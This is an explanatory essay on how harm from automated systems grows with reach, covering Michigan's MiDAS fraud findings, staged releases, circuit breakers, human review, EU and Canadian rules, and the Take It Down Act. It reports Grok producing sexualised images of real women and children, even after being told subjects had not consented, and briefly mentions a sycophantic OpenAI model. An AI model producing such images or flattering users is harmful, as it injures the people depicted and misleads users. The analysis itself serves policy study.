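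The final class had about 3,200 members, Bridge Michigan (2024) reports, so the average share is about $6,250 before legal fees. WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that the lawyers had received 9,989 submissions through a website for possible victims. The state's own review had covered cases involving 49,910 people.

Michael Pitt, a lawyer for the claimants, said every member of the class would get back more than 100 per cent of their losses, with substantially more for those who had been through a traumatic event. That may well be true of financial losses, but money can't restore the years between the loss and the repayment. Most people with a fraud case weren't in the class.

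The state also had difficulty leaving MiDAS. An organisation that reorganises around a system can stop the harmful part and still depend on the rest for years. Michigan had replaced the staff who used to do the work, and the same software handled ordinary claims, so the state couldn't turn everything off. In 2022 it announced a $78 million replacement, which it expected to be fully working in 2025, ten years after the automatic fraud findings ended.

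### Whether damage grows faster than reach

In Michigan, damage grew faster than reach, but it can also grow in proportion to reach or more slowly.

Damage grows in proportion to the number of people affected if each additional person suffers the same loss and takes the same effort to help. Wrongful account lockouts roughly fit this pattern if the platform has enough staff. Damage grows faster if victims depend on the same limited capacity for repair, or if the failure also removes the alternatives they would have used.

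Damage grows more slowly if the new audience overlaps with the old one, or if most of the people at risk have already seen the item. A wrong answer about the dose of a rare drug mainly endangers people who take it, so after it has reached them, another million views may add little harm. Some repairs also take the same work however many people need them. Cloudflare's engineers needed one good file to restore most of their services worldwide, and would have needed the same file if they had a tenth as many customers.

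A more general objection is that wide reach speeds up detection. Suppose one in 1,000 victims reports a fault and the operator reacts after ten reports. About 10,000 people will then suffer harm before the operator reacts, whether the service is large or small. The large service just gets there sooner. If the operator then takes T hours to stop the fault, and R people suffer harm every hour, the total is

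10,000 + R × T

Suppose harm is detected once it has affected 10,000 people, and the response takes another 24 hours. A service that harms 100 people an hour then harms 12,400 in total, and one that harms 10,000 an hour harms 250,000. The larger service has 100 times the reach but only about 20 times as many victims. Detection can therefore make damage grow more slowly than reach, but it doesn't make the larger service safer, and for a very large one nearly all the harm occurs during the response.

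The calculation also depends on reports getting through. An automated test caught an outage at Cloudflare within three minutes, and OpenAI noticed its sycophantic model within days. But MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and still ran for 22 months. Some victims didn't know they had been accused, few could get through by phone, and each appeal looked like a separate dispute. Above a certain volume, more victims can delay detection, because their complaints overwhelm the people who would have to notice the pattern.

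### When scale changes the kind of harm

McKenna and Hartzog's *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (2026) distinguishes two effects of growth. When "scale is more", an activity produces more of the same harm, though not necessarily in proportion to its growth. When "scale is different", a new kind of harm appears. By these definitions, the longer queue in Michigan is mostly an example of "scale is more".

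Facial recognition gives a clearer example of the second. One camera that misidentifies people can get someone turned away from a concert, and a hundred such cameras can do it a hundred times. If cameras cover every public place, nobody can go anywhere in public anonymously. Even people whom the cameras always identify correctly lose their anonymity, so fixing the misidentifications wouldn't restore it.

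The economic network effect can also create a new problem by making a large social network hard to leave. Suppose 50 friends would all prefer another service, but only if at least 30 of them moved. Each may stay because the others do. McKenna and Hartzog call this a collective action problem and point to users' attempts to find a replacement for Twitter. A small forum with the same faults would lose its members more easily.

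The line between "more" and "different" is less sharp than the names suggest. McKenna and Hartzog illustrate the distinction with vaccination, since herd immunity appears only above a certain vaccination rate. But infections usually fall as vaccination rises towards that rate, so even this change is partly gradual. Anonymity also disappears gradually, one street at a time. The distinction is most useful for choosing a remedy. Paying each misidentified person deals with "more", but no amount of individual compensation restores anonymity on the street.

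They also draw on the legal scholar Paul Ohm, who argues that a platform with a billion users is more than a hundred times as powerful and potentially harmful as one with ten million. One reason he gives is that people might feel more compelled to prevent a small harm to a million of a billion users than the same harm to ten of ten thousand. The injury rate is the same in both cases, but a million victims are 100,000 times as many as ten, so the preference makes sense even if harm grows only in proportion to the number of users. His other reasons, that large platforms escape local regulators and that size brings power, are better arguments that harm grows faster than the number of users, though they are still arguments rather than measurements.

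McKenna and Hartzog don't conclude that greater scale always calls for more regulation. When an activity becomes common, people have more reason to develop protections against it, which may reduce the harm in each case. Victims may be less prepared for rare misconduct than for a familiar scam.

### The value of waiting

Delaying a release that might cause irreversible damage has value because the decision-maker can learn more first. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), worked this out independently. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A developer can build on preserved land later, but may be unable to restore it after building. Someone who compares only average costs and benefits, ignoring what they could learn by waiting,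 will build too readily.

The same reasoning applies to software. Suppose a new system would bring a gain of 10 a month for two months, in thousands of euros. There is a 5 per cent chance that it has a defect, in which case it brings no gain and causes damage of 400. Releasing it now is worth

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 400 = −1

A company that had to choose between releasing now and never releasing would give up the project. But suppose it can test the system for a month, at no extra cost, and the test always reveals the defect. It then loses the first month's gain, and releases only a sound system:

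0.95 × 10 = 9.5

If the company could instead undo the defect completely for 20, releasing now would be worth

0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 18

Testing would still be worth 9.5, so the company should release at once. The probability of a defect is the same in both cases, so the decision depends on the cost of the damage. Waiting becomes the better choice when that cost exceeds 190.

Releasing the system also reveals the defect, perhaps sooner than a test would, which is a good reason to release it if the damage is easy to undo. But if the damage can't be undone, the company learns about the defect too late to avoid the loss.

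Reach can reverse the decision. Suppose the gain grows in proportion to the number of users, but the harm grows with its square, as it does in a queue with fixed staff. Starting from the defect that costs 20, the values are:

| Number of users | Cost of the defect | Value of releasing now | Value of testing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 20 | 18 | 9.5 |
| 10 times as many | 2,000 | 90 | 95 |
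| 20 times as many | 8,000 | −20 | 190 |

If harm grew only in proportion to users, releasing now would stay the better choice at every size.

The value of waiting also depends on how much the test reveals. In the original example, with damage of 400, waiting is worth 9.5 if the test catches every defect and 7.5 if it catches 90 per cent. If it catches only half, waiting is worth −0.5, and the company would do better to drop the project. A small test is especially likely to miss faults that appear only when many people use a system at once.

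## Oversight before and during release

In a *staged release*, a company gives a change to a small share of users first, then extends it to more users in steps, continuing only if no fault appears. It can also add controls that slow or stop the spread of a fault that testing missed.

### Releasing to a few users first

Suppose a fault harms one user in 10,000 on a service with 100 million users, and one in 50 of those harmed reports it. A full release harms 10,000 people. A first stage of 1 per cent reaches a million people and harms about 100, and the chance that at least one of them reports the fault is

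1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The size of the first stage matters a great deal:

| Share of users in the first stage | People harmed | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 18% |
| 1% | 100 | 87% |
| 3% | 300 | 99.8% |

If nobody in the 1 per cent stage reports the fault, the company might widen the release to 10 per cent. That harms about 900 more people and almost certainly produces a report. On average, the staged release harms about 220 people before the company stops it, compared with 10,000 in a full release.

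This assumes that the company recognises the first report as a sign of the fault. Suppose one user in 10,000 complains about something in a normal week. A stage of a million users then brings in about 100 complaints, give or take ten, and nobody would notice two more from the fault. Even at full release, the fault would add only 200 complaints to the usual 10,000, which vary by about 100 from week to week. To find a rare fault, the company has to read the complaints and sort them by type, not just count them.

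Each stage of a release also has to contain the effects of the change. Cloudflare introduced its database change gradually in November 2025, but the resulting faulty file went to every machine. If the harm is irreversible, 100 victims may already be too many, which makes it more valuable to test without real users first.

### Faults that a small stage misses

Some harms take too long to show up during a short release stage. A wrong fraud flag may do nothing until the customer applies for a mortgage. If harm takes three months on average to surface, with the timing otherwise random, only about 7 per cent of it surfaces within a week. The chance of a report during a one-week stage then falls from 87 per cent to about 14 per cent.

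Random selection can also leave out most of a small group. Suppose the fault locks out all 2,000 people who use a particular screen reader. A 1 per cent stage includes about 20 of them, and the chance of a report is 33 per cent. Inviting 200 of them would raise that chance to 98 per cent, but the company would have to know in advance that they were at risk, and it would expose more of them to the fault.

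Faults that depend on connections between users are the hardest to catch with a staged release. Suppose only people with a new sharing button can pass on a false rumour, and the rumour has a reproduction number of 1.5 once everyone has the button. If the button first goes to a random 1 per cent of users, only about one in 100 of the people each user reaches will also have it. The reproduction number is then 0.015, so the rumour dies out almost immediately and the button looks harmless.

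Releasing the button to everyone in one city would be a better test. If 80 per cent of the people each user reaches live there too, n\* is 1.2 and the rumour can spread widely. But the fault may then affect the whole city, and people elsewhere may use the button differently.

### What sets off a brake

A *circuit breaker* is a rule that automatically slows or halts a process when a measurement crosses a set limit. Other safeguards leave the decision to the user but make sharing a little harder.

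| Brake | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Halt of the whole US stock market | The S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | Trading stops for 15 minutes |
| The same, at the highest level | The index falls 20% | Trading stops for the day |
| Pause in a single US share | Quotes stay at the edge of a permitted price band for 15 seconds | Trading in that share stops for five minutes |
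| WhatsApp's forwarding limit | A message has already passed through a chain of at least five forwards | Users can forward it to only one chat at a time |
| Prompt before sharing | A user is about to share an article without opening it | The app asks whether they want to read it first |
| Virality circuit breaker | A topic spreads unusually fast | The platform stops recommending it while staff check it |

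### Trading halts since the flash crash

American stock exchanges have had market-wide trading halts since 1988. They revised the rules in 2012, and that year the SEC also approved price bands for individual stocks.

The market-wide halt went off four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March it went off after only one second of trading. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), prices became less volatile soon after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The index still closed 7.6, 9.5, 12 and 5.2 per cent down on the four days, so on three of them it ended below the level that had triggered the halt. Investors had good reasons to sell in a pandemic, and a halt is meant to interrupt a fall that feeds on itself, not to hold prices up, so these losses don't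 mean the halts failed.

The working group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so the industry was judging its own rules. The group also could not observe how the same days would have gone without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a more demanding method, comparing changes in an affected group with changes in a comparison group. It found that halts increased both volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after trading resumed. But they also increased trading volume and brought back buyers for the shares that had fallen most. The return of buyers is probably the more important effect, since a shortage of them caused much of the damage in 2010.

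Trading halts may also cause some of the selling they are meant to stop, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins (the "magnet effect"). The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that prices in March 2020 appeared to fall faster as they approached the limit, but this is weak evidence because a market has to be falling hard to reach the limit at all. WFE, the stock exchanges' international trade group, found more direct evidence against the effect, in that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, though WFE's members run the halts.

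For a single share, the band depends on the average price over the previous five minutes. A large company's share with an average of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 occasions in 2025 when a share reached the edge of its band, but only 10,763 pauses. In nearly nine cases out of ten, trading returned to normal within 15 seconds, so waiting briefly before acting avoids many unnecessary pauses. There were 8,787 pauses in 2024, but the increase doesn't show whether the brake did more good.

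In *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, Hughes, Ritter and Zhang found that large, short-lived price swings were less common under the bands than before individual stocks had any such protection. Other things changed over the same years, so the bands may not be the only cause. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the bands permanent, records that the evidence of a benefit depended on the method of analysis.

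Safeguards that pause trading can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, the single-share rule caused 1,278 pauses, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded products, most of which were funds that hold a basket of other shares. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that other safeguards kept nearly half of the shares these funds held from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Without those shares trading, the funds' prices fell rapidly. But the price of a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly, even though all of those shares had opened on time, so the safeguards can't fully explain the price swings.

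Many trading pauses were avoidable. The exchanges changed how they set the day's first reference price for a share that hadn't traded in the opening auction, and Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan* that pauses fell by more than 75 per cent after the change. Most of the earlier pauses had probably been caused by a poor reference price rather than disorder in the market. A platform that wants to slow fast-spreading posts also has to choose the right baseline, because 10,000 views in an hour is ordinary for a celebrity but extraordinary for a schoolteacher.

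### Slowing messages and posts

WhatsApp can't read its users' encrypted messages, so its forwarding limit depends only on how often people have forwarded a message. After introducing the limit in April 2020, the company reported a 70 per cent drop in highly forwarded messages. That drop includes true messages as well as false ones, and people also forward useful advice during a pandemic.

The limit is also weaker than it looks, because one chat may be a group. If a message goes to a group of 200 people and 1 per cent of them forward it to another group of that size, n\* is 2 even though each person uses only one chat. Melo, Vieira and colleagues modelled an earlier version of the limit in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019) and concluded that it could delay a message considerably but wouldn't stop highly viral content from spreading through public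 groups.

Prompts delay users by only a few seconds. Twitter's 2020 figures show that people who saw its test prompt to read an article before sharing it opened articles 40 per cent more often. However, people can open a false article without recognising that it is false. Another kind of prompt asks people to think about accuracy. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence that this improves people's ability to tell false information from true by 10 to 20 per cent.

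Bak-Coleman and colleagues used about 10.5 million Twitter posts from the 2020 US election to estimate what such measures would do across a platform. The posts came from 454 bursts of activity around false or misleading claims. For each burst, they estimated how much attention grew when accounts with many followers joined in, and how quickly it faded. They then simulated the burst again with different measures to slow its spread.

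A small reduction in sharing by everyone had a larger effect on the total. The cascade formula gives almost the same results if n\* starts at 0.78, a value chosen here to fit:

| Reduction in sharing | Fewer posts, simulation | Fewer posts, cascade formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 26% | 26% |
| 20% | 40% | 41% |
| 40% | 56% | 59% |

The agreement suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the ordinary way shares multiply in a cascade. It doesn't confirm that a real prompt would reduce sharing by 10 per cent, or that the effect would last once people got used to it.

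The simulated circuit breaker looks even more impressive. Reducing "virality" by 10 per cent four hours into every burst cut the total number of posts by 45 per cent, while deleting everything on the topic at that point cut it by 56 per cent. But the 10 per cent is misleading. In the model, the expected number of posts in the next five minutes is

exp(α + βv)

where v is virality, α sets the baseline and β sets how strongly posting responds to v. If βv is 7, for example, reducing v by 10 per cent multiplies the expected number of posts by e^(−0.7), or about 0.5. The breaker therefore halves posting almost at once. Showing posts to 10 per cent fewer people would be a much milder measure, closer to the 10 per cent reduction in sharing.

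Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that no single measure would be effective enough at a realistic strength, so they also simulated a modest combination:

- a 10 per cent cut in virality after two hours, for 5 per cent of bursts
- removal after four hours of a fifth of the bursts that the breaker had slowed
- a 10 per cent reduction in sharing by everyone
- continued bans for accounts that Twitter had already removed, and a ban after three incidents for verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers

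Together, these measures reduced the number of posts by 53 per cent. A stricter version, which slowed twice as many bursts and lowered the threshold for bans, reduced it by 63 per cent.

The breaker acts on one burst in 20, chosen at random, so even if it stopped each of those bursts instantly, it would prevent only about 5 per cent of posts on average. Most of the 53 per cent must therefore come from the bans and the reduction in sharing. A breaker could do much more if the platform used it on the largest bursts, which contain most of the posts.

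The bans have a serious drawback. Any post, repost or quotation about a false claim counts as a strike, so a journalist who quoted three false claims to correct them could lose her account. Slowing the spread of a topic before anyone has checked it can also hold back accurate reporting. In October 2020 Facebook limited the spread of a New York Post story about Joe Biden's son Hunter while it waited for fact-checkers. In a 2024 letter to a congressional committee, Mark Zuckerberg said the company shouldn't have done so. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes a similar trade-off, in which changes to a whole system may work better than prompts to individuals, but prompts pose less risk to free expression and depend less on the willingness of technology companies to cooperate.

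The combined results are all simulated. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that a real trial would have required Twitter to apply the measures to millions of people. Their model also leaves out bursts it couldn't reproduce well, such as those driven by news coverage. The simulation is useful for comparing measures, but its exact percentages are not very reliable.

### Why reviewing one decision at a time falls behind

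A circuit breaker only gives people time to check. Many organisations instead rely on a person to review each decision, and that person can review only a limited number in a given time.

Suppose a reviewer needs 40 seconds per post, so she can remove 90 an hour, while the copies of a false post double every ten minutes. If x is the number of copies in circulation, g their growth rate and c the number she removes per hour, then

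dx/dt = gx − c

Suppose a reviewer can remove about 90 copies of a harmful post an hour. The number of copies falls only if she removes them faster than new ones appear. If the number doubles every ten minutes, each copy produces new ones at a rate of about 4.2 an hour, so she will never catch up if there are more than about 22 copies when she starts. Ten reviewers could handle up to about 216 copies, but an unchecked post reaches that number only 33 minutes after it reaches 22. Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that every post the reviewers look at is a harmful copy.

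Reviewers also make mistakes. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) cites a study for the European Commission in which people overseeing algorithmic decisions gave correct oversight only about half of the time, mainly because they followed their organisation's goals instead of principles for responsible AI. This short position paper presents no new data, and one study of particular decisions can't give an error rate for reviewers everywhere. But the result fits what happened in Michigan, where the state later reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings that had involved an investigator.

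Review can make the results worse. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Reviewers correct half of the errors but also overturn 2 per cent of the 9,900 correct decisions, which adds 198 new errors. The total rises from 100 to 248. When a program is usually right, reviewers must overturn very few of its correct decisions to avoid adding more errors than they remove.

Kennedy and colleagues also note that companies tend to concentrate human attention on their most valuable accounts, which leaves less for ordinary users. They add that the reviewer may become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system she could barely influence.

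Authority to halt the whole system avoids the problem of speed, because stopping 22,000 copies takes no longer than stopping 22. It still matters whether the halt waits for a person. In March 2020, automatic messages stopped trading in more than 9,000 shares. The MWCB Working Group describes how the futures exchange CME, which wasn't connected to that feed, had staff stop trading by hand after they heard the news on a conference call. They did so about a minute after each limit was reached, and in the meantime traders bought and sold about 4,400 contracts. The CME staff were expecting a halt and were already on the call, so an ordinary company with nobody on duty would take much longer.

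This suggests a different division of work, in which people decide in advance what should trigger a halt, software carries it out within seconds, and people decide afterwards whether it is safe to restart. Kolt and colleagues similarly argue that manual oversight may not work at scale and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings. One shortcoming is that the models doing the checking share some flaws with the systems they check.

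Halting an automated system stops its good decisions as well as its bad ones. Suppose an hour's halt costs €10,000 and an hour of running with a fault costs €200,000. Halting is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 5 per cent, so it saves money on average even if 18 out of 20 halts are false alarms. The calculation changes if people depend on the service. Stopping a benefits system can leave claimants without money for food, so the agency needs another way to pay them before it can use its authority to halt the system. Kolt and colleagues argue that where harm cascades, each delay multiplies it, while the losses from acting early usually just add up. That is a good reason to accept some false alarms, but a weaker one when a fault doesn't spread.

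Someone also needs the authority to halt the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that the activity of many agents can overload oversight faster than people can intervene. Organisations whose agents share a platform each control only their own agents, so they would have to agree before anything goes wrong on how to halt them all.

### Legal duties based on reach

The Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on the services with the widest reach, those with more than 45 million users. They must assess four groups of risks: illegal content; effects on fundamental rights; effects on elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence, harm to public health and harm to minors. They must do this at least once a year and before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks.

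The assessment must cover the design of recommender systems, and the law's preamble suggests considering how many people could be affected and whether the harm could be reversed. Who has to make the assessment depends on reach, and reversibility can then influence how they respond to the risks.

According to Hacker and colleagues, the AI Act counts a general-purpose model's risk as systemic only if it is significant, specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and able to spread at scale to the products built on them. They object to the second condition because an older model can do just as much harm. They also point out that a model could lose its classification when better ones appear, even if its risks had not changed.

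The European Commission can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk using criteria other than the amount of computation used in training. Under one criterion, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 businesses there have registered to use it. The code of practice that accompanies these rules lists speed, reach and difficulty of reversal among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk. But Hacker and colleagues note that it names only four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination is not among them, so a company may give it less attention.

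### Legal duties based on the use and its consequences

The AI Act has a separate category for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits, with no minimum number of users. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can override a decision or stop the system, and know that people tend to trust computers too readily. When the Commission considers adding a use to the list of high-risk uses, it must consider how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. Kolt and colleagues observe that it isn't clear what information would be enough to change the list.

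These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before then, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making ties duties to reversibility more directly. Federal departments complete a questionnaire about each system, which places it at one of four levels:

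| Level | Expected impact | Can the system make the final decision alone? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, usually reversible and brief | Yes |
| II | Moderate, likely to be reversible and short-term | Yes |
| III | High, difficult to reverse and ongoing | No |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | No |

These rules would have applied very differently to Michigan's fraud system. Michigan has only about 10 million people, so the system could never have met a threshold of 45 million users. Under the AI Act, it would probably count as high-risk. Under Canada's directive, its findings would probably belong at level III or IV, because people lost homes as a result, and a person would have had to make each final decision. That might have prevented many of the errors, but not all, since Michigan's own investigators were often wrong.

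### Whether thresholds miss small systems

The main objection to user thresholds is that a system with few users can affect many people. Suppose a fraud database has 60 customers, all banks or phone companies, that together serve 30 million people. It has only 60 direct users, but its outputs can reach more people than most social networks do, and the people in its files may not know it exists. Changing the threshold for direct users wouldn't fix this. Even the AI Act's figure of 10,000 businesses would miss a supplier whose 60 customers included every large bank.

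The objection is correct about what such thresholds measure, but that isn't enough reason for lawmakers to abandon them. Hacker and colleagues accept that a threshold can have good practical purposes, such as giving companies certainty, sparing small ones heavy costs, and directing enforcement to the most likely sources of harm. They want the law to state these purposes openly and stop implying that everything below the threshold is safe. The Digital Services Act also imposes basic duties on smaller platforms, and other laws cover credit files and personal data.

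A list of high-risk uses covers some of the small systems that a threshold misses, but it can also burden a firm that screens only a dozen applicants a year, and it leaves out any harmful use that nobody has thought to list. Counting everyone affected would be closer to the definition of reach, but a supplier often doesn't know how many people its customers serve. Regulators could require business customers to report that number to the supplier, at least for decisions that are hard to reverse. The 60 companies in the example already know how many customers they check against the database, so reporting it would take little work.

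## Remedies after the harm has spread

Once a harmful output has got past every test and safeguard, people can still limit the damage or repair some of it. Their options depend largely on records kept before anything went wrong.

| Remedy | What it restores | Records needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping further exposure | Nothing, but fewer people see the item | Where each copy is, and a fingerprint of the file |
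| Informing people already exposed | The chance to change their minds or protect themselves | Who received which output, and when |
| Correcting copies | A person's standing with other organisations | Who received the record, and how they identify the person |
| Compensating people | Money they lost | Each decision, what it cost, and how to reach the person |
| Withdrawing or deleting the system | Nothing, but it makes no new errors | Which data went into which model, and who uses it |

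Suppose a hospital's chatbot tells 3,000 patients the wrong dose of a drug. If the hospital has logged each answer with the patient's name, it can phone those 3,000. If it knows only that 400,000 people used the chatbot that quarter, it has to warn all of them. Fewer than one in 100 needs the warning, and most people will probably ignore it.

Logs also affect who can go to court. In the TransUnion case, only the 1,853 people whose false terrorist warnings had gone out to other businesses could sue over them. But a hospital's log of who asked about which drug could do harm if it leaked, so there is a good reason to delete it eventually. If harm takes three months on average to surface, with the timing otherwise random, only about 28 per cent of victims will notice it before the hospital deletes a log it keeps for a month. Keeping the log for a year raises that to 98 per cent.

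Platforms rarely contact people who have already seen a harmful post. The Oversight Board told Meta to remove the doctored video of the menstrual health campaigner, which was part of a larger series. Kitson (2026), in *Meta ordered to remove deepfakes and improve AI security*, reports that some of the series had drawn tens of millions of views. The Board recommended labels, warning screens and lower ranking for misleading AI content, but none of these would inform the people who had already watched.

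### The Grok images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could use a short text prompt to ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person. Some did this in replies to women's selfies and coached one another on what to ask for, according to The Guardian's summary of research at Trinity College Dublin. Because Grok posted the images on X, other users could see both them and how to get similar ones.

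The widely quoted figure of three million sexualised images comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. The New York Times (2026) explains that CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced between 29 December and 8 January. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 of children. It then scaled the result up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok had made in that time, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows:

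(12,995 / 20,000) × 4.6 million ≈ 3.0 million

Sampling error would shift this total by only about 30,000 either way. The same method gives about 23,000 sexualised images of children, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The definitions are a bigger source of doubt. CCDH did not assess whether people had consented to the edits, according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, and one person may appear in many images, so three million is not a count of victims. The figure for children is extrapolated from 101 images, and not every sexualised image of a child necessarily meets the legal definition of child sexual abuse imagery. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) is therefore too firm in stating that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

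Other counts suggest the estimate is about right. The New York Times ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, checked a selection by hand, and estimated a total of 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. That is about 200,000 a day, compared with CCDH's 270,000 for men, women and children together. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal attire in 53 per cent of more than 20,000 images. In the Trinity College research, nearly three-quarters of about 500 posts were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors. Lack of consent was therefore clearly common, though that fraction can't simply be applied to the three million.

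In January xAI and X limited Grok's image tools to paying users, banned edits that put real people in revealing clothes, and blocked the feature in places where such images were illegal. According to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*, Reuters found that Grok still generated sexualised images even when users told it that the subjects had not consented.

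Restrictions on new images also did not remove the old ones. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, a week after the sampling period ended. If the sample was typical, about 6,700 such images were still accessible across the platform. Even after X removed posts, the image files stayed available at their direct web addresses.

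Nobody knows how many copies people saved or posted elsewhere. Outsiders also have trouble counting what is on X itself. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that the platform blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised images there, many of which had nothing to do with Grok.

### What regulators have done about Grok

Governments moved quickly at first. Within about a week in January 2026, the British media regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X; Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok; and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores (Hancock, 2026, *International Regulators Draw The Line On AI-Generated Explicit Imagery*).

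Decisions about what had already happened have taken much longer. By October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but hadn't decided whether X broke the law. If it thinks X did, it must issue a provisional view and let X respond before making a final decision. It can't investigate the creation of images in the separate Grok app because of gaps in how British law covers chatbots. But it persuaded the company to restrict that app, including by blocking pornographic images for users in Britain.

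As of 3 December 2026, the European Commission had not reached a decision in its investigation. By then X had published three annual risk reports under the Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle found that none had assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week, but she questions whether Europe needs new rules more than enforcement of existing ones.

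In the United States, Minnesota passed its own ban, and xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick, who runs the blog Techdirt and has no sympathy for such tools, thinks xAI is right because the law is written too broadly.

If Ofcom and the Commission both fine X, the money will go to public budgets. The people in the pictures will still need a way to get the images removed.

### The Take It Down Act

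The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lets people demand the removal of intimate images of themselves that were published without their consent. It also makes knowingly publishing such images a crime, whether they are real or "digital forgeries" that look authentic. For images of adults, prosecutors must also show that the publisher caused or intended harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

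Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a short statement that the person believes in good faith that there was no consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the rule covers public websites and apps that mainly host users' content, as well as any that trade in nonconsensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

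The Take It Down Act covers only certain kinds of nudity and sexual content, so many of Grok's pictures may fall outside it. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) notes that an ordinary swimsuit photo would likely not qualify. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini may not qualify either.

The removal duty may not cover deepfakes. The criminal part of the Act names digital forgeries separately, while the removal part mentions only "intimate visual depictions". The Congressional Research Service says a court could infer that Congress left forgeries out of the removal duty. But the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, so it seems more natural to read the duty as covering both.

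For posts that spread quickly, 48 hours is a long time, about 120 half-lives of a post on Twitter. Victims may also take much longer than that to request removal, or never do so, because finding a deepfake of oneself usually means uploading a photo to an image search tool, as Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) notes.

The duty to remove copies is also narrow. A platform must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". A cropped version isn't identical, and the Act doesn't expressly require platforms to stop someone from uploading the picture again. A request to one platform has no effect on the others, so a woman whose picture is on 30 sites has to make 30 requests.

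### Early enforcement and wrongful removal

The Federal Trade Commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites soon after the removal duty began, Newsroom America reports. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people whose requests had gone unanswered. As far as public reports show, it has not yet brought a case against a platform for missing the deadline.

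Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* describes a first conviction under the act, a second criminal case, and the seizure of two web domains that published forged intimate images. The first person convicted was James Strahler of Ohio, who had more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, according to the Department of Justice. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, and those crimes probably account for most of the sentence.

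Critics worry that the removal duty will lead platforms to take down lawful images too. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that nonconsensual images do serious harm but calls the Act a tool of mass censorship. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University has described its incentives as "shoot first, ask questions never", according to The Straits Times' *US enforces law to crack down on sexual deepfakes* (2026). She fears that people will use it against trans people, sex workers whose images are consensual, and political speech the administration dislikes.

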